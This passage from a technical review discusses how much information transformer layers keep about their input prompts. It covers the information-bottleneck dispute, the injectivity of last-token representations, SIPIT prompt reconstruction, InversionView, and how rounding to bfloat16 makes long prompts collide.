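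Mutual information is difficult to use here because standard networks are deterministic. The prompt $X$ fixes the representation $T$, so $H(T \mid X) = 0$ and the mutual information equals $H(T)$. If no two prompts share a representation, $H(T)$ equals $H(X)$ at every layer, even in an untrained network. With continuous inputs, such as images with real-valued pixels, the mutual information is infinite for any layer whose activations vary continuously, because a real number with unlimited precision can hold unlimited information.

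Researchers add noise to the activations or sort them into bins to get a finite estimate of the information that varies between layers. The estimate depends on the choice of noise or bins. Suppose four equally likely prompts give the activations 0.1, 0.2, 0.6 and 0.9. Bins of width 0.5 put the first two together and the last two together, which gives 1 bit. If the next layer multiplies everything by 10, the activations become 1, 2, 6 and 9. Each now falls into its own bin of the same width, so the estimate rises to 2 bits. This does not violate the data-processing inequality, because the second layer received the exact activations rather than the bin numbers.

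### The information-bottleneck dispute

In *Opening the Black Box of Deep Neural Networks via Information* (2017), Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby trained small networks to classify 12-bit patterns. They divided the range of each neuron's tanh output, from −1 to 1, into 30 bins, and used the binned values to estimate how much information each layer contained about the input and the correct label $Y$ during training.

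The estimates of $I(X;T)$ and $I(T;Y)$ both rose at first. Then, in a much longer phase, $I(X;T)$ fell while $I(T;Y)$ stayed high. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby concluded that the networks first fit the labels and then compress the input by discarding details they don't need. They attributed the compression to the randomness of stochastic gradient descent and argued that it helps networks perform well on new data.

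Saxe and colleagues replied in *On the Information Bottleneck Theory of Deep Learning* (2018) that the second phase comes from combining tanh with binning. For example, a tanh neuron with a weight of .5 and four equally likely inputs, −2, −1, 1 and 2, has outputs of about −.76, −.46, .46 and .76. These fall into four different bins, so the estimate is 2 bits. If training raises the weight to 5, the outputs are all within .0001 of −1 or 1. They then fall into only the two outermost bins, and the estimate drops to 1 bit. The four outputs are still different, so a later layer with exact arithmetic could separate them.

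A ReLU neuron with the same inputs outputs zero for both negative ones, so it loses the information that distinguishes them. But its positive outputs are unbounded and move further apart as the weight grows. With bins of the same width, the estimate is 1.5 bits at both weights.

Saxe and colleagues found no comparable compression phase in networks with ReLU or linear units, and some of these networks still performed well on new data. With tanh units, the phase appeared even when each training step used the whole dataset, which removes the randomness that was supposed to cause it. This is strong evidence that compression is neither a general stage of training nor the reason that networks generalize.

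Part of the original idea held up. Networks did compress input features that were irrelevant to the task, although the total information about the input could keep rising. This compression happened while the networks were fitting the labels, not in a later phase.

### Token identity under three training objectives

In *The Bottom-up Evolution of Representations in the Transformer*, Voita, Sennrich and Titov (2019) trained the same transformer architecture for translation, left-to-right language modelling, and masked language modelling, where the model fills in hidden words. At each layer, they grouped the vectors of frequent tokens with k-means clustering, which assigns each vector to the nearest of a fixed number of centres. They then estimated the mutual information between a vector's cluster and the input token at that position.

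In the left-to-right model, the estimate fell with depth. This fits its objective of predicting the next token, which doesn't directly reward preserving the current one. In the translation encoder it fell much less, probably because the decoder needs information about the exact words. The masked model's estimate fell at first, then recovered in the top two layers, where the model has to reproduce a word for its own position.

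Clustering makes these estimates depend on large differences between vectors. If two tokens share a cluster but are always at slightly different places within it, the estimate counts their identities as lost. The recovery in the masked model is therefore consistent with the data-processing inequality. Small differences may have grown large enough to affect the clusters again, or attention may have brought information back from neighbouring positions.

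Rizwan and colleagues found a different pattern from the one in the left-to-right model. Using probes, they found that token identity partially recovers in the later layers of Llama and Gemma models, even though these models also predict the next token. The two studies do not directly contradict each other, because the Llama and Gemma models are much larger than those of Voita and colleagues, and a trained probe can use small differences that clustering ignores.

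### Entropy from binary features

In *Binary Autoencoder for Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models*, Cho, Yang and colleagues (2026) learn the discretization instead of fixing bins in advance. They train a small network to turn each vector into a list of on-or-off features and then rebuild the vector from that list. Training discourages features that are on too often or that tend to switch on together. If the features are nearly independent, the sum of their individual entropies approximates the entropy of the whole set. On artificial vectors built from $r$ random bits, the estimates were close to $r$.

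Cho and colleagues applied the method to Llama 3.2-1B with 262,144 texts, taking vectors at the first, second, fourth and further positions up to the 1,024th. At every layer, the estimate rose with the number of preceding tokens and then levelled off. Deeper layers had higher estimates and levelled off later. They infer that each layer has a fixed bandwidth, beyond which it discards or distorts information about the context.

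The levelling off could also come from the autoencoder, which can count only the differences its features capture. Exact mutual information would keep growing as the prefixes get longer. As the next part explains, the last token's vector almost certainly differs for every prefix, so its exact entropy equals that of the prefixes. The rise with depth more plausibly means that information about the context takes up more of the variation between vectors, which makes it easier for the autoencoder to capture.

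The same caution applies to Cho and colleagues' result for few-shot prompts. For film reviews, the estimated entropy at the last position fell as they added solved examples, and they conclude that examples help a model by removing information that the task does not need. But if different prompts still have different vectors, the examples cannot have removed that information completely. They may instead have shrunk it enough that the autoencoder no longer detects it.

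### Why different prompts get different vectors

Nikolaou and colleagues prove their theorem on distinct last-token vectors by comparing two prompts $s$ and $s'$. Let $r(s;\theta)$ be the last-token representation of $s$ in a model with the weights $\theta$, and consider the squared distance

$$h(\theta) = \lVert r(s;\theta) - r(s';\theta)\rVert^2$$

1. Every part of the model is real-analytic, which means that a power series describes it around each point. The distance $h$ is therefore real-analytic too.
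2. A real-analytic function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of volume zero, much as a curve has no area in a plane.
3. At least one choice of weights separates the two prompts. If the last tokens differ, the model can pass their embeddings through unchanged. If the prompts first differ earlier, one head can attend almost entirely to that position and copy its token.
4. The weights that make $s$ and $s'$ collide therefore have volume zero. There are finitely many pairs of prompts, so the weights that make any pair collide also have volume zero.
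5. Random initialization from a continuous distribution avoids this set with probability one.
6. A gradient step can stretch or bend a region of weights, but it cannot press a region with positive volume into a set with none, apart from exceptional cases that themselves have volume zero. Training therefore avoids collisions too.

The theorem requires a finite vocabulary, a limited prompt length, smooth activation functions such as GELU, and a finite number of gradient steps. Someone could still build a model with collisions by hand, for instance by giving two tokens the same embedding.

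von Strauss extends the result to the last token's vector at each intermediate layer. He also points out that it does not cover gradient clipping or low-precision updates, both of which are common in the training of large models. For actual models, the theorem is a good reason to expect distinct vectors, but researchers still have to check.

Nikolaou and colleagues first compared all pairs of 100,000 prompts, about 5 billion in total, and counted two vectors as colliding if they were less than $10^{-6}$ apart. In Llama-3.1-8B, the smallest distance between any two was 0.001 after the first layer, 0.129 in the middle and 0.620 at the end. Vectors also grow longer with depth, so the increase does not mean that deeper layers separate prompts better. When von Strauss divided such distances by the typical vector length at each layer, they stayed roughly constant.

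Random prompts are rarely similar, so Nikolaou and colleagues also ran a harder test. They took the ten prompts whose last-token vectors were closest to those of other prompts, added every token in the vocabulary to each one, and compared the resulting vectors. In Gemma3-1B, they again found no collisions among about 343 billion pairs.

### Reconstructing the prompt

Nikolaou and colleagues also introduced SIPIT, an algorithm that recovers a prompt from the vectors at one layer. It starts at the first position, runs the model on candidate tokens and keeps the one whose vector matches the stored vector. It then repeats this for each later position, using the tokens it has already recovered. It uses gradients to choose which candidates to try first.

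The causal mask makes this feasible because it allows SIPIT to test one position at a time. There are about $10^{94}$ possible prompts of 20 GPT-2 tokens, but this method needs at most about a million trials. On 100 such prompts, SIPIT recovered every token from GPT-2 Small, taking an average of 28 seconds per prompt. Trying candidates in random order also worked but took more than an hour. In a version of Mistral-7B with weights rounded to 4 bits, SIPIT recovered 50 shorter prompts exactly and tried only about 60 of the 32,000 possible tokens per position.

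SIPIT uses the vectors at all positions, but the theorem covers only the last one. With only the last vector, the algorithm could not confirm the first token before moving on to the second, so the search would grow exponentially with prompt length. Nikolaou and colleagues leave an efficient method for this case to future work. Their experiments therefore show that SIPIT can recover a prompt from all of a layer's vectors, but not that any method can recover a long prompt from the last vector alone.

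SIPIT also shows how much the choice of decoder matters. In the models that Rizwan and colleagues studied, linear probes identified tokens least well in the middle layers. SIPIT recovered prompts from every layer of GPT-2 that Nikolaou and colleagues tried, with only a slight increase in running time. It has an advantage over a probe because it can run the model itself and already has all the earlier tokens.

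### Inputs that give nearly the same vector

If every prompt has its own vector, exact inversion always returns the whole prompt and does not indicate which parts of it matter at a given layer. Huang, Panwar and colleagues (2024), in *InversionView*, therefore look for all inputs whose activations are close to the one they want to interpret. For an activation $z$, a function $f$ that computes it from the input, and a distance $D$, this set is

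$$B_\epsilon(z) = \{x : D(f(x), z) \le \epsilon\}$$

Whatever the inputs in the set have in common counts as information in the activation. If the inputs all contain the same name but otherwise differ, the activation represents the name.

There are too many possible inputs to test them all, so Huang and colleagues train a second model to generate inputs from an activation. They then run the original model on each generated input and check whether its activation is within the threshold. This check removes wrong inputs, but it cannot find inputs that the second model never generates. If the second model missed a whole group, the activation would seem more specific than it is. In one case study, Huang and colleagues enumerated inputs directly to make sure this had not happened.

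One case study uses a two-layer transformer that counts letters. Given a string such as "vvzccvczvvvzvcvc|v:", it must answer 8, the number of times "v" occurs before the bar. The trained model is right 99.5% of the time. Huang and colleagues set the threshold at 10% of the activation's length and looked at an input with three "g"s.

| Activation | What the inputs within the threshold share |
|---|---|
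| At the target letter, after the first attention block | The letter "g", with a count of 3 or 4 |
| At the target letter, after the first feed-forward block | The letter "g" and a count of 3 |
| At the colon, in the second layer | A count of 3, with various letters |

The feed-forward block amplifies differences in the count. The second attention block then moves the count to the colon, where the answer must appear, without most of the information about the letter's identity. Activation patching supported this account, since replacing the first layer's attention output at the target letter changed the answer as much as replacing every relevant activation.

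Whether the letter disappears and the count appears depends on the threshold. With a small enough threshold, the set at the colon would again contain only inputs with "g". Huang and colleagues chose thresholds that produced coherent groups, which is reasonable for forming hypotheses but gives the researcher some influence over the result. Reporting the set for several thresholds would show which properties affect the activation most.

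### Long prompts and rounded numbers

*Transformers need glasses! Information over-squashing in language tasks* (Barbero, Banino and colleagues, 2024) compares a prompt with a copy that repeats the last token once more. It proves that if the influence of position fades to zero with distance, the last-token vectors of the two prompts become arbitrarily close as the prompts grow longer. This result seems to conflict with the injectivity theorem.

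Averaging explains why. Suppose a head attends equally to all tokens in a string of one 0 followed by 1s, and each token's value is the digit itself. With $n$ tokens the head outputs $(n-1)/n$, and with one more 1 it outputs $n/(n+1)$. The difference is

$$\frac{n}{n+1} - \frac{n-1}{n} = \frac{1}{n(n+1)}$$

The two outputs differ by .009 for 10 tokens and by .000011 for 300 tokens. Many language models store activations in bfloat16, a 16-bit format in which neighbouring numbers just below 1 are .0039 apart. Both outputs for 300 tokens round to .9961, so in this example later layers receive the same number.

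The injectivity theorem covers prompts up to a fixed length. There are finitely many such prompts, so there is a smallest distance between the vectors of any two, and that distance is almost surely above zero. Barbero and colleagues let the length grow without limit, so the smallest distance can shrink towards zero without reaching it, as $1/(n(n+1))$ does. Both results hold in exact arithmetic. In practice, two prompts collide when the distance between their vectors falls below what the number format can represent.

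The experiments are also compatible. In GPT-2 Small, Nikolaou and colleagues found that the smallest distance between prompts' vectors rose with prompt length at first and then levelled off. However, they sampled ordinary text, where two prompts are unlikely to differ only in one repeated final token. Von Strauss divided the distance between vectors by the number of positions where the prompts differ, and found that this ratio shrank as the context grew for the pairs hardest to separate.

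Rounding a model's weights has a different effect from rounding its activations. Nikolaou and colleagues rounded the weights to 4 bits and found no collisions, because rounded weights still produce finely graded activations. The collisions that von Strauss found came from rounding the activations themselves.

Barbero and colleagues link their theorem to errors in Gemini 1.5, a Google model from 2024. When they asked it how many 1s a string contained, its errors grew quickly with length, and 100 was by far its most common answer. The theorem applies to this task because strings of $n$ and $n+1$ ones differ by one repeated token. When asked for the last digit of a long run of 1s ending in 0, Gemini began to answer "one" at about 300 digits. It did much better when the 0 came first.

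These errors fit the theory but do not establish that the vectors had become identical. Barbero and colleagues examined internal vectors in Gemma 7B, a smaller open model, rather than in Gemini. Gemini's answers also improved considerably with a hint that the digit was "not necessarily a 1". The hint doesn't reveal the digit, so the 0 must still have been recoverable from the prompt's representations. The error without the hint therefore arose in the information that reached the position where Gemini produces its answer.

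### Recoverable information that the model does not use

Nikolaou and colleagues write that if a probe fails, "it is not because the information is missing". In exact arithmetic this is almost certainly right for the prompt as a whole. But a failed probe can still reveal something about the model, because the next layer is also limited. It applies a few fixed operations to the vector and cannot search through candidate tokens as SIPIT does. A difference of 0.001 between two vectors is enough for an exact search to tell two prompts apart, but it may barely change the next layer's output.

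Recovering information from a layer does not establish that the model uses it. Testing for use requires an intervention. In the letter-counting model, the correct answer is 3 whether the three letters were "g" or "c", but the vector at the colon still differs slightly between the two cases, so an exact method could recover the letter from it.
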